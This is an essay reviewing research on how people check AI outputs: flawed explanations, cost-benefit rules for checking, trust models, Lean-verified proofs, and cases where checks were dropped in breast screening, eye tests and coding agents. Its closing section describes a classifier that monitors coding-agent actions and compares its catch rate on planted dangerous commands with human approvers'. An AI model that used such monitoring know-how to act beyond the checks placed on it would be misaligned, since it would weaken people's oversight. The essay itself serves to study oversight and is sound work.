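Arguments against an answer may help because readers are bad at finding the weak points in an argument for it. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how bad they are at this in *Critical or Compliant?*. A model judged whether everyday moral situations, described in a picture and a short text, were acceptable and explained its judgments in writing. The researchers left some explanations sound and planted a flaw in others: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail.

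Each of 800 people read one explanation, said whether it contained an error, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Explanation | Reported an error | Trust in the system |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Readers who noticed a planted flaw rated their trust at 1.99 on average, while those who missed it rated theirs at 3.12, almost as high as for a sound explanation. Explanations can therefore lower trust when they should, if readers notice the flaw. Missing steps are the hardest flaw to notice because readers have nothing on the page to object to. They were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined explanations from six models, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of the explanations. Some of these omissions may have been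 harmless, since people often leave out obvious steps.

The researchers also varied the tone by adding words such as "perhaps" or "definitely". Readers reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, although their trust and their agreement with the verdict hardly changed. These rates appear to include explanations without errors, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. However, Park and colleagues report that the effect was largest for missing steps, which suggests that a confident tone also leads readers to overlook real errors.

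Participants were asked outright whether there was an error, so people reading for their own purposes might notice even fewer flaws. The experiment also did not measure whether anyone acted on the model's judgement.

### Evidence beside the explanation

Someone checking a factual claim can read the documents behind an argument. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to assess. Each claim came with a language model's verdict, a score for the model's certainty and two documents the model had used, which participants could click to open. They then chose either to use the verdict or do more research.

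One group received explanations of the verdict, and another received explanations of why the model was certain or uncertain. The remaining group saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the score.

| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used correct verdicts | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used incorrect verdicts | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |

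The small differences in how often the groups used the verdicts were not statistically significant. All three groups could tell correct verdicts from incorrect ones fairly well. Participants most often named the documents as a basis for their decisions.

The last row is the most relevant to monitoring. People with explanations opened fewer documents and seemed to judge the verdicts about as well, as one would hope if explanations justified less checking. But the study was not designed to show that the groups judged equally well, and people who read explanations of the verdict used slightly more of the incorrect verdicts. Reading an explanation also takes effort. The explanations quoted the documents, so they may have worked more as summaries of the evidence than as accounts of the model's reasoning.

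People who trusted the system more tended to use the explanations more and the documents less. One participant who did not trust it wrote that they had to check its claims. The users who trust a system most may therefore be the least likely to discover that an explanation misrepresents its source.

### More right answers without better judgement

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and advice from the language model GPT-5.1. The advice was right 75% of the time, judged against the verdicts of three car experts. Half the participants also received written explanations. Separately, half saw what the model had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone.

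| | No explanation | Explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions, overall advice only | 61.8% | 63.9% | +2.1 points |
| Right decisions, separate verdicts also shown | 63.1% | 66.9% | +3.8 points |
| Followed right advice, all participants | 69.9% | 74.6% | +4.7 points |
| Overrode wrong advice, all participants | 40.0% | 37.7% | −2.3 points |

Mishra and colleagues use "appropriate reliance" for the share of right decisions. Explanations significantly increased it across the whole experiment, but the increase came from people following the advice more. The 4.7-point rise applied to the 75% of cases where the advice was right, so it added about 3.5 points to overall accuracy. The 2.3-point fall applied to the 25% where the advice was wrong and subtracted only about 0.6 points. The net gain is about 2.9 points, halfway between the two increases in the table. If the system had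 been right half the time, the same changes in behaviour would have added only 1.2 points.

People given explanations overrode wrong advice less often, but the difference was not statistically significant, so explanations did not clearly make people worse at catching errors. They did not make people better at it either, and their effect on how often people followed advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice. The best group scored 66.9%, lower than someone would have scored by accepting all the advice. About two-thirds of all overrides replaced right advice with a wrong decision.

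The separate verdicts had a stronger effect of the same kind. When the verdicts from the photographs and the specifications agreed, showing them led participants to follow right advice more often (80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%) but to override wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was equally accurate whether or not the two verdicts agreed. Participants treated the agreement as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model.

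Mishra and colleagues suggest that the explanations did not help people catch errors because the explanations described how the system reached its advice without adding evidence about the car. A buyer who reads that the mileage justifies the price still has to know what such a car normally costs to judge that claim.

### What separates help from persuasion

Evidence that readers can check for themselves seems to work better. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a trivia tournament in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI systems. For some questions, a team gave its own answer, saw two systems' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Someone who always knew which of the two systems to pick would have been right 77.6% of the time.

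When explanations cited specific clues from the question, players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often. In one case, one system agreed with the team's answer with 95% confidence, while the other gave a different answer with 80% confidence. A player preferred the second system's explanation because it cited the text of the question, and the team switched to that system's answer, which was right. However, the researchers did not assign explanations at random, so those with clues may have come from better systems or accompanied easier questions.

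Gor and colleagues also looked at which features of an explanation predicted that its answer was right and which predicted that players would choose it. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were among the best signs of a right answer. Quotations and wording that resembled the question influenced players more. Grounding in the question's evidence was the only feature among the top predictors of both correctness and players' choices. A system can quote a clue and still misunderstand it, so a quotation alone doesn't show that the answer is right.

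Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues with a similar result. Explanations from a language model increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. Warren and colleagues caution that participants opened the sources only 22% to 28% of the time. The researchers had vetted the sources for quality, so people may have been reacting to names they recognised.

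Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, whom Mishra and colleagues cite, argue that an explanation is most useful when it lets people verify the answer. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a system reads 90 of 100 scans correctly, and each explanation names a finding that a physician can look for. She can confirm the finding for 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
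|---|---|---|---|
| Finding confirmed | 72 | 2 | 2.7% |
| Finding not confirmed | 18 | 8 | 31% |

Before looking at the scans, she should expect 10% of the answers to be wrong. Checking each scan for the finding gives her reason to be much more confident in some answers and much less in others. If the explanations are equally fluent for right and wrong answers, their fluency gives her no reason to change the 10% estimate for any scan, even if it makes her feel more confident.

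This also explains why the same explanation can inform one reader and only persuade another. An expert trivia player can tell whether a clue fits an answer, and a student who could solve an exam problem with more time may recognise a good objection to the model's solution. A reader who can't judge the clue or the objection can judge the explanation only by its style.

### From the laboratory to work

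Most of this evidence comes from people doing unfamiliar tasks. In 20 of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were laypeople, and seven of the studies used simulated AI instead of a working system. Professionals know more, but Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with clinicians shows that this may not be enough to reject wrong answers. The clinicians worked with written cases, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have examined the cases more carefully with real patients.

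Errors are also far more common in experiments than in most systems a hospital would buy. In the studies of hotel reviews and exam problems, half of the answers were wrong. Suppose a system is right about 950 of 1,000 scans, and physicians respond to its answers as Palod and colleagues' participants did when given arguments for and against. They would reject about 27 of the 50 wrong answers, but also about 307 of the 950 right ones. Under the formula for joint accuracy, replacing every rejected answer would do much more harm than good. It would be better for the physicians to take a second look at the scans whose answers they rejected, but they would still have to reread about a third of all the scans.

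Physicians might also put less effort into checking such a system, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters seem to have done with their more accurate one. Laboratory results could then overstate how many errors explanations help people catch. They could also understate the number, because a physician who uses one system for months has time to learn what its explanations look like when it is wrong.

The trivia tournament offers some evidence that people can learn when to trust an AI system. When their two AI systems disagreed, teams picked the correct one more often in later rounds, and on one measure their success rose from 27.1% to 75.0%. But the teams soon found out whether an answer was right. Participants in the used-car experiment didn't get that feedback, and physicians often get it late or not at all.

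## Deciding which outputs to check

A physician who takes a second look at 334 of 1,000 scans and finds 27 errors has reread about twelve scans for each one. That is time well spent if each error would have left a cancer untreated, but not if it would have put a scan in the wrong folder. A check is worth making if the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than what it costs:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

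Here *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check catches the error if there is one, *L* is the loss from an uncaught error, and *c* is the cost of the check.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to turn doctors' notes into billing codes. The system gets 2% of the codes wrong, and each wrong code costs the hospital $1,000. A clerk can check a code against the notes, which takes $15 worth of her time and catches half of the errors. A check therefore saves 0.02 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $10 on average, which is less than it costs, so she should skip it.

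By the same rule, she should check if the error rate *p* is above a threshold of *c*/(*d* × *L*), which here is 3%. The threshold also determines how much testing a hospital needs before its staff can stop checking. By the rule of three, 100 test cases without an error would bring the upper bound on the error rate down to 3%. If a wrong code cost $100,000, the threshold would be 0.03% and the hospital would need 10,000 error-free cases.

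The rule does not account for errors that checking introduces. If the clerk also changed 1% of the correct codes to wrong ones, each check would cost a further 0.98 × 0.01 × $1,000 = $9.80. That would cancel almost all of the $10 benefit, before counting her time.

If the clerk skips a check and the code is wrong, most experiments would count this as overreliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this way of judging reliance outcome-graded, and objects that nobody can apply it until they know the result. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with identical details and the same AI recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so following the recommendation counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although the loan officer could not have told them apart. They prefer a strategy-graded standard, under which people should follow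 their own judgment or the AI's, whichever they can expect to be better given what they know at the time. Similarly, the checking rule can justify leaving an output unchecked even if that output later proves wrong.

### Which explanations reduce monitoring

Suppose the billing system starts highlighting the sentence in the notes that supports each code, so a check takes only $6 worth of the clerk's time. A check still saves $10 on average, so she should now check every code. The explanation makes it worthwhile for her to monitor the system more, although it is no less reliable than before.

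Now suppose there are no highlights, but the clerk learns that errors are concentrated in records with handwritten notes. These make up 10% of the records and have an error rate of 11%. The other 90% have an error rate of 1%, so the overall rate is still 2%. Checking a record with notes saves $55 on average, and checking any other record saves $5. Each check costs $15, so she should check only the records with notes.

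The effect on monitoring depends on how much she would have checked without help. If a wrong code cost $2,000 instead of $1,000, an ordinary check would save $20, and without help she should check everything.

| For 1,000 records | Wrong code costs $1,000 | Wrong code costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No help | Check none | Check all, for $15,000 |
| Highlighted sentence | Check all, for $6,000 | Check all, for $6,000 |
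| Knows that handwritten records are riskier | Check 100, for $1,500 | Check 100, for $1,500 |

Both kinds of help lead a clerk who would otherwise check nothing to check more. If she would otherwise check everything, highlights make each check quicker, but only the knowledge about handwritten records gives her a reason to leave some codes unchecked. If she had both kinds of help and a wrong code cost $2,000, she should go back to checking everything, because even the safer records would be worth checking at $6 each.

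An explanation therefore justifies less monitoring if it shows that some outputs are safe enough to leave unchecked. Other information can do this too. Fok and Weld mention photographers who use a camera's automatic exposure but override it in snowy landscapes, where they know it goes wrong. They also describe a user who knows that a system almost never gives false positives, so the user accepts its positive answers and checks only the negative ones. Confidence scores can also help, as in Chapagai and colleagues' study of chest X-rays.

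A merely reassuring explanation lowers the clerk's estimate of *p* without changing any of the four quantities in the rule, so she skips checks she ought to make. Even a sound estimate can go out of date, and once she stops checking typed records, someone else has to track their error rate.

### Trust as planned monitoring

Ferrario's view that trust is a quantity builds on a mathematical model by Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023), in *How much do you trust me?* It starts from what a person expects to gain by relying on someone or something. If *s* is their confidence of success, *G* the gain from success and *L* the loss from failure, then:

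stakes = *s* × *G* − (1 − *s*) × *L*

The model's first axiom is that trust falls as planned monitoring increases, if the other party's perceived reliability stays the same. Trust is 1 when the person plans no monitoring and approaches 0 as monitoring grows without limit. The second axiom is that, for a given level of planned monitoring, trust rises with the stakes. "Stakes" usually means how much someone could lose, but in this model a larger possible loss makes the stakes smaller.

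Loi and colleagues illustrate this with Claire, a chief executive who relies on her employees to complete a project. Success would bring in $150,000 and failure would cost $100,000. Without monitoring, she would be 60% confident of success, which gives stakes of $50,000. She plans to spend $65,000 on monitoring, which raises her confidence to 86% and the stakes to $115,000. On the simplest assumption about how monitoring improves her confidence, one version of the formula reduces to:

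trust = 1 / (1 + ln(stakes with monitoring / stakes without monitoring))

Claire's trust level is 1 / (1 + ln 2.3), or about 0.55. She is quite sure the project will succeed, but she trusts her employees only a little more than half as much as she could, because much of her confidence comes from her plan to supervise them. A chief executive who was 86% confident without monitoring would have a trust level of 1.

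The 0.55 figure depends on a parameter that sets how quickly monitoring reduces trust. Another parameter value that Loi and colleagues consider would give 0.43. They would choose the value by asking Claire how much she trusts her team at low levels of monitoring, and they advise against comparing figures from different contexts.

The model measures Claire's trust but does not determine how much she should monitor. In her case, spending $65,000 on monitoring raises the stakes by exactly $65,000, so she expects a net gain of $50,000 with or without monitoring. Her trust would be 1 without monitoring and 0.55 with it, but she has no financial reason to prefer the higher figure.

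The model extends the checking rule to cover whether to rely on the system at all. Suppose each correct billing code saves the hospital only $10 compared with coding by hand. Relying on the system unchecked would then yield 0.98 × $10 − 0.02 × $1,000, a loss of about $10 per record. A check would save $10 but cost $15, so checking would only increase the loss, and the hospital should not use the system.

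Loi and colleagues also point out that people sometimes leave others unsupervised because supervision would not work, as with an employee who ignores all feedback. The same can happen with AI. If an explanation were so persuasive that the clerk caught only 10% of errors instead of 50%, a check would save only $2 and she would be right to skip it. She would then be monitoring less because her checks had got worse, without having any better grounds for trust.

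### Cheaper checks in a maze

There is some evidence that people behave roughly as the rule recommends. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people who accept wrong answers from an AI system have often chosen not to check them, because checking takes effort and they make that effort only if it seems worthwhile.

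In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the path to the suggested exit highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could discover the mistake.

In small and medium-sized mazes, highlighted paths made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, 50 squares wide, people with highlighted paths accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The path saves little effort in a small maze, which is easy to solve without help, but in a large one following the path is far quicker than searching for the exit.

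Other participants received the path as written directions (such as "left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze. In medium and large mazes, they accepted more wrong suggestions than people with highlighted paths did, and about as many as people with no explanation. The directions contained the same information as the highlighted paths but took much more work to use.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried making mistakes as obvious as possible by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version. In another study, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

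The rule may also explain why the ten-cent bonus in Yin and colleagues' speed-dating experiment made no significant difference. Participants had no way to check whether someone would want a second date, so *d* was close to zero and the bonus gave them little more reason to check.

In the maze studies, some explanations reduced overreliance, but they did so by getting people to check more, as with the clerk's highlighted sentences. The mazes were also an unusually favourable case, because each wrong suggestion came with a mistake that anyone could see, such as a line going through a wall. A heatmap of a chest X-ray gives no equally obvious sign that the AI is wrong.

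### Explanations that people can verify

Fok and Weld think most of the conflicting results on explanations arose because people could use only some of the explanations to verify the answer. They listed 29 tasks from earlier studies and noted whether people with explanations did better than both people alone and the AI alone.

| | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Explanation allowed verification, and the pair did better than either alone | 5 |
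| No verification, and the pair did better, but also did so without explanations | 3 |
| No verification, and the pair did not do better | 21 |

The five successes were the mazes, trivia questions, questions about Wikipedia articles and two sets of multiple-choice questions. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results had appeared, so knowing which had worked could have influenced their judgment. Rating the explanations before running new experiments would be a better test.

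Explanations that look alike can differ in whether they let a user verify an output without reading the whole text. If a system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in a reliable encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the user can confirm the answer from that sentence. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the user still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may conclude that the film was terrible.

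Verification can also confirm an answer without being able to refute it. A valid path proves that a maze has a way out. If the path runs through a wall, the maze may still have a way out, and someone who finds the flaw has to solve the maze from the beginning to know.

Small changes to a task can make an explanation useless. If the question is which of three exits has the shortest route, a path to one exit shows that a route exists but not that the others are longer. Showing the shortest path to each exit would make the routes easy to compare, and Fok and Weld expect this to solve the problem, but the user would still have to trust that each path was the shortest one to its exit.

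Fok and Weld consider verifiability more important than faithfulness for a single decision. They imagine an image classifier that is right only 10% of the time but provides explanations that let users recognise every correct answer. Avery, who is right 80% of the time on her own, accepts those answers and works out the rest herself, which raises her accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. Blake, who is right half the time on his own, improves to 55%.

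Neither of them has any reason to trust this classifier. It helps them only because checking every output is so easy.

### Making people think first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggests that people rarely analyse individual recommendations and instead form general rules about when to follow the system. Someone who has decided that the system is usually right may not look at its explanations, however easy they are to check.

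Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing functions, which are designs that push people to think for themselves, for example by making them wait before they see the system's explanation. These designs reduced overreliance significantly more than showing explanations alone did. However, according to Vasconcelos and colleagues, they also made people follow correct recommendations less often, and participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues report that the designs mainly benefited people who enjoy demanding mental work.

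A milder approach is to leave out part of the explanation. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. They were given suggested solutions with full, partial or no explanations. Partial explanations reduced overreliance in both studies.

Forcing people to think makes them monitor a system more, whether or not the extra monitoring is worth the effort. If the billing clerk had to code every record herself before seeing the system's answer, she would lose most of the time the system was meant to save. Requiring this only for the handwritten records would make more sense.

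### Recruiters with a better system

The checking rule also predicts that people will check less as a system improves. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* sets out a model in which this can make final decisions worse. A recruiter can follow an AI system's recommendation or make an effort that always reveals the right decision. A right decision is worth 1 to her, and the effort costs less than half of that. She makes the effort only if the chance that the recommendation is wrong is greater than the cost, which is the checking rule with *d* and *L* both equal to 1.

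Suppose examining a candidate takes effort equivalent to 0.2 of the value of a correct decision, and she cannot tell which of the system's recommendations are wrong. If the system is right 75% of the time, the chance of an error is 0.25, so she examines every candidate and always decides correctly. If it is right 85% of the time, the chance of an error is only 0.15, so she examines none and decides correctly 85% of the time. After subtracting her effort, she is better off with the more accurate system (0.85 instead of 0.8). Her employer, who wants the right candidates and doesn't do the checking, gets worse decisions. A hospital can have the same problem if its physicians do the checking and its patients are harmed by the errors.

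Dell'Acqua tested the idea with the professional recruiters Buijsman describes. The recruiters judged from résumés whether candidates had the mathematical ability for a software job, and Dell'Acqua knew the candidates' scores on an international test. In the table, the figure for each AI system is the average for recruiters without AI plus the system's estimated effect.

| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Always right |
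|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per résumé | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 85% system spent about 11 seconds less on each résumé than those with the 75% system, a clear difference. But they spent almost as long as recruiters with no AI. Recruiters with the 75% system were the unusual group, because they worked harder than anyone else.

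The evidence that the better system led to worse decisions is weaker than Buijsman's summary suggests. The difference of one percentage point in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.5), and so could the difference in clicks. Recruiters with the 85% system did worse only on a ten-point score that also counted their confidence, and that difference was borderline significant (*p* = 0.05 to 0.06).

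Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same figures. He argues that recruiters with the 85% system relied on it too little. They would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it, but their own judgement brought them down to 74%. The last column of the table supports him. Those recruiters knew that their system's recommendations were almost always correct, and still overrode it often enough to get about 15% of their decisions wrong.

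Collins also points out that the recruiters' instructions differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. They described the 85% system as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the 75% system as performing "well" and making "some" mistakes. He suspects that the wording mattered more than the numbers. He doubts that a new experiment would reproduce the difference in accuracy, but he is more optimistic about the difference in time.

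The experiment is therefore good evidence that people put in less effort with a better system, as the rule predicts, but poor evidence that this harms their decisions. It also shows that time spent on an output is a crude measure of checking, since extra effort achieves little if *d* is low. Recruiters with the 75% system spent 50% more time on each résumé than those without AI and gained about three percentage points, partly because of the recommendations themselves.

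### Outputs that carry their own check

Some AI systems can supply evidence that lets people check their outputs effectively with little effort. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) considers what this requires of AI agents that write software. He calls an agent's reason legible if another person can read it, contestable if the agent also states what would overturn it, and verifiable if someone can check it against what the agent does.

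Suppose an agent has to combine two conflicting versions of a program and reports that it kept the newer one. A supervisor can approve this, but she wouldn't know whether the choice was sensible. If the agent adds that the older version still used a service that no longer exists, she can look for that service in the code. If the agent invented the reason, the check would expose it.

A reason that one person can verify may be only legible to another. Lumbroso had AI agents build a mobile app in a programming language he could not judge. He could test whether each of the app's functions did what he wanted, but he could not verify the agents' reasons for writing the code as they did. His examples come from his own projects, so they show that this kind of supervision is possible, but not that it works better than other kinds.

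Mathematics offers much stronger checks. Fok and Weld compare useful explanations to the certificates that computer scientists use for certain hard problems, such as whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding such a colouring can take an extremely long time, but anyone who has one can confirm that it works just by checking each connection.

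A formal proof is similar. Its author writes every step in a language that a program such as Lean can check, and the program rejects the proof if any step does not follow. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, reported in November that about 45% of the manuscripts (roughly 325) came with proof code that a computer can check.

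According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. The manuscripts contain solutions or progress on 372 of them, fewer than one in ten. A hospital would not use a diagnostic system that succeeded so rarely, but the model's failures on other problems do not weaken a proof that Lean has accepted. Avery could likewise use a classifier that was usually wrong.

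Lean verifies that the proof proves the formal statement, but the reader still has to check that this is the statement she cares about. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Suppose someone writes it in Lean as "beyond any number there are primes *p* and *q* that differ by at most two". This allows *p* and *q* to be the same prime, so it follows from the ancient result that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept the proof, and a reader who saw only the title and the successful check would believe the conjecture had been proved.

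In Lean's standard library, dividing a number by zero gives zero, so a formula that includes division may not mean what a mathematician would assume. A theorem may rest on assumptions that contradict each other, in which case it is true but never applies. Authors can also add their own axioms, so a reader needs to see which axioms the proof uses.

She also has to compare the code with the manuscript, which may include claims the code doesn't prove. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Lean would reject a proof if such an error made a step invalid. But if the error were in the formal statement and the altered statement happened to be provable, Lean would accept the proof.

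These checks require someone who knows both the mathematics and Lean, but they take far less work than reading the whole proof. The statement of a theorem and the definitions it depends on may fill a page or two when the proof fills a hundred. For the 55% of manuscripts without proof code, a reader who doubts the result must check the argument line by line or wait for someone else to do so.

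## Reducing checks in practice and keeping reliance justified

Proof checkers such as Lean work only where someone can state exactly what a correct output is. Doctors and software developers rarely can, but some have still stopped making checks that used to be routine. The cases of breast screening in Sweden, eye tests for people with diabetes, and AI agents that write software show what evidence these doctors and developers relied on.

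### One radiologist instead of two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram, so that one can catch cancers the other misses. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could decide which mammograms needed the second reading. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read the rest.

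The AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the readings the clinics dropped were mostly second readings that checked the first radiologist's work. They kept the second reading only where a high score suggested it was likely to find something.

Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, with almost the same number of false alarms (772 and 765). These figures do not show how many cancers the omitted second readings would have caught, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening and before the next one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

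The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above that of standard screening. It passed narrowly, because the data are compatible with anything between 35% fewer interval cancers and 18% more. The news site ecancer reported that AI reduces cancer diagnoses in the years after screening by 12%, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The trial is good evidence that dropping most second readings did no great harm, but weak evidence that it reduced interval cancers.

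Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard-reading group, a statistically significant difference. These percentages imply about 420 known cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, although random assignment should have made the groups about equally healthy. Standard reading would presumably have found some of the 65 extra cancers at a later screening. Others might never have caused symptoms, and finding those raises the percentage without helping the women. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive of the cancers still confined to the milk ducts, but among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the lowest grade.

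Explanation played a small part. For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious spots on the image. It hid the marks until radiologists turned them on, which the researchers told them to do only after reading the mammogram themselves. The marks helped radiologists check their own reading, but the score alone determined how many radiologists read the image. Radiologists saw the scores as well as the marks, so the trial cannot show how many of the extra cancers they found because of the marks. Measuring that would require another group of women whose radiologists saw scores without marks.

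The radiologists still used their own judgement. The researchers told them to recall women in the highest-risk 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. Recalling every woman with a score of 10 would have led to about 3,800 recalls from that group alone, compared with 1,110 recalls in the trial. The results therefore support using Transpara with a radiologist, not without one. They come from 16 mostly experienced radiologists, one make of mammography machine and one version of the software.

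Clinics may be able to drop more readings than this. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that in another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone detected about as many cancers as standard reading. A clinic that wanted to remove the remaining radiologist would need evidence of that kind, because MASAI did not test AI alone.

### Eye tests without an eye doctor

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can cause blindness if it is not treated in time. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for this damage in photographs of the eye. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at a primary care office take the photographs, and the software reports whether the patient should see an eye specialist. If it finds nothing, no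 doctor has to look at the photographs.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites. Before the trial, they locked the software and set targets of detecting more than 85% of patients with more than mild retinopathy and clearing more than 82.5% of the others. Judged against specialists' readings of better photographs and scans, the software detected 87.2% and cleared 90.7%. Only 198 of the patients analysed had the condition, so the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 82%. An almost identical system had detected 97% in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the photographs, which clinic staff took after four hours of training.

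The system missed about one case in eight, but only one of the 38 patients whose retinopathy threatened their sight. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations, so for many patients the alternative to screening without a doctor is no examination. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a randomised trial, ACCESS, in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%.

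In the missing examination, an eye doctor looking for retinopathy might also have noticed signs of another disease, which IDx-DR is not designed to detect. In the trial, 11 patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the system flagged only five of them. A clinic that drops a check needs to consider what other problems the check helped doctors find.

IDx-DR is more explainable than many neural networks because it has separate detectors for the kinds of damage that eye doctors look for, such as small haemorrhages, and another algorithm that combines their results. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that this design makes the system more robust and lowers the risk of ethnic bias. The design gave them a reason to expect the system to work, but they still needed the trial to measure how often it did.

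The trial's results may not hold in a different setting. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's use on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. Staff could not photograph 10.5% of the patients, and the software rejected the photographs of another 26.1%, compared with only 4% in the American trial. When the software gave a grade, it matched an eye doctor's in 54.2% of cases, was too severe in 41.0% and was too mild in 4.8%.

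Much of the gap in usable photographs probably comes from differences in procedure. In the American trial, staff could retake photographs and widen the patient's pupils with eye drops, which almost a quarter of patients needed. The German study allowed neither. It also included some patients who had already been treated for retinopathy. The FDA authorised the system only for people without a previous diagnosis, so these patients fell outside the contract and the American results were not good evidence about them.

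Hunfeld and colleagues consider overestimates safe because they lead to unnecessary referrals rather than missed disease. The rejected photographs are a more serious problem because they were more common among older patients and those with small pupils or cataracts. If a clinic treats "no result" as "no disease", these patients lose the check without a replacement.

### Coding agents that stopped asking

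AI coding agents write software and run commands on the user's computer, including commands that can delete files or send data elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), its agent originally asked the user to approve every command and file change. In August 2026, the company made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. In this mode, a separate automated check called a classifier examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

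Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had switched from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

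That is plausible, but interruptions are an imperfect measure of monitoring. Users made about 32% of them to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more human input.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the strongest evidence for dropping approvals. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, an outside company replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands. Readers can calculate from the published totals how often the testers caught commands the classifier missed, and vice versa.

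| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Keeping the human check alongside the classifier would have stopped only six more commands. The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Under the checking rule, approvals that catch so few errors are worth little.

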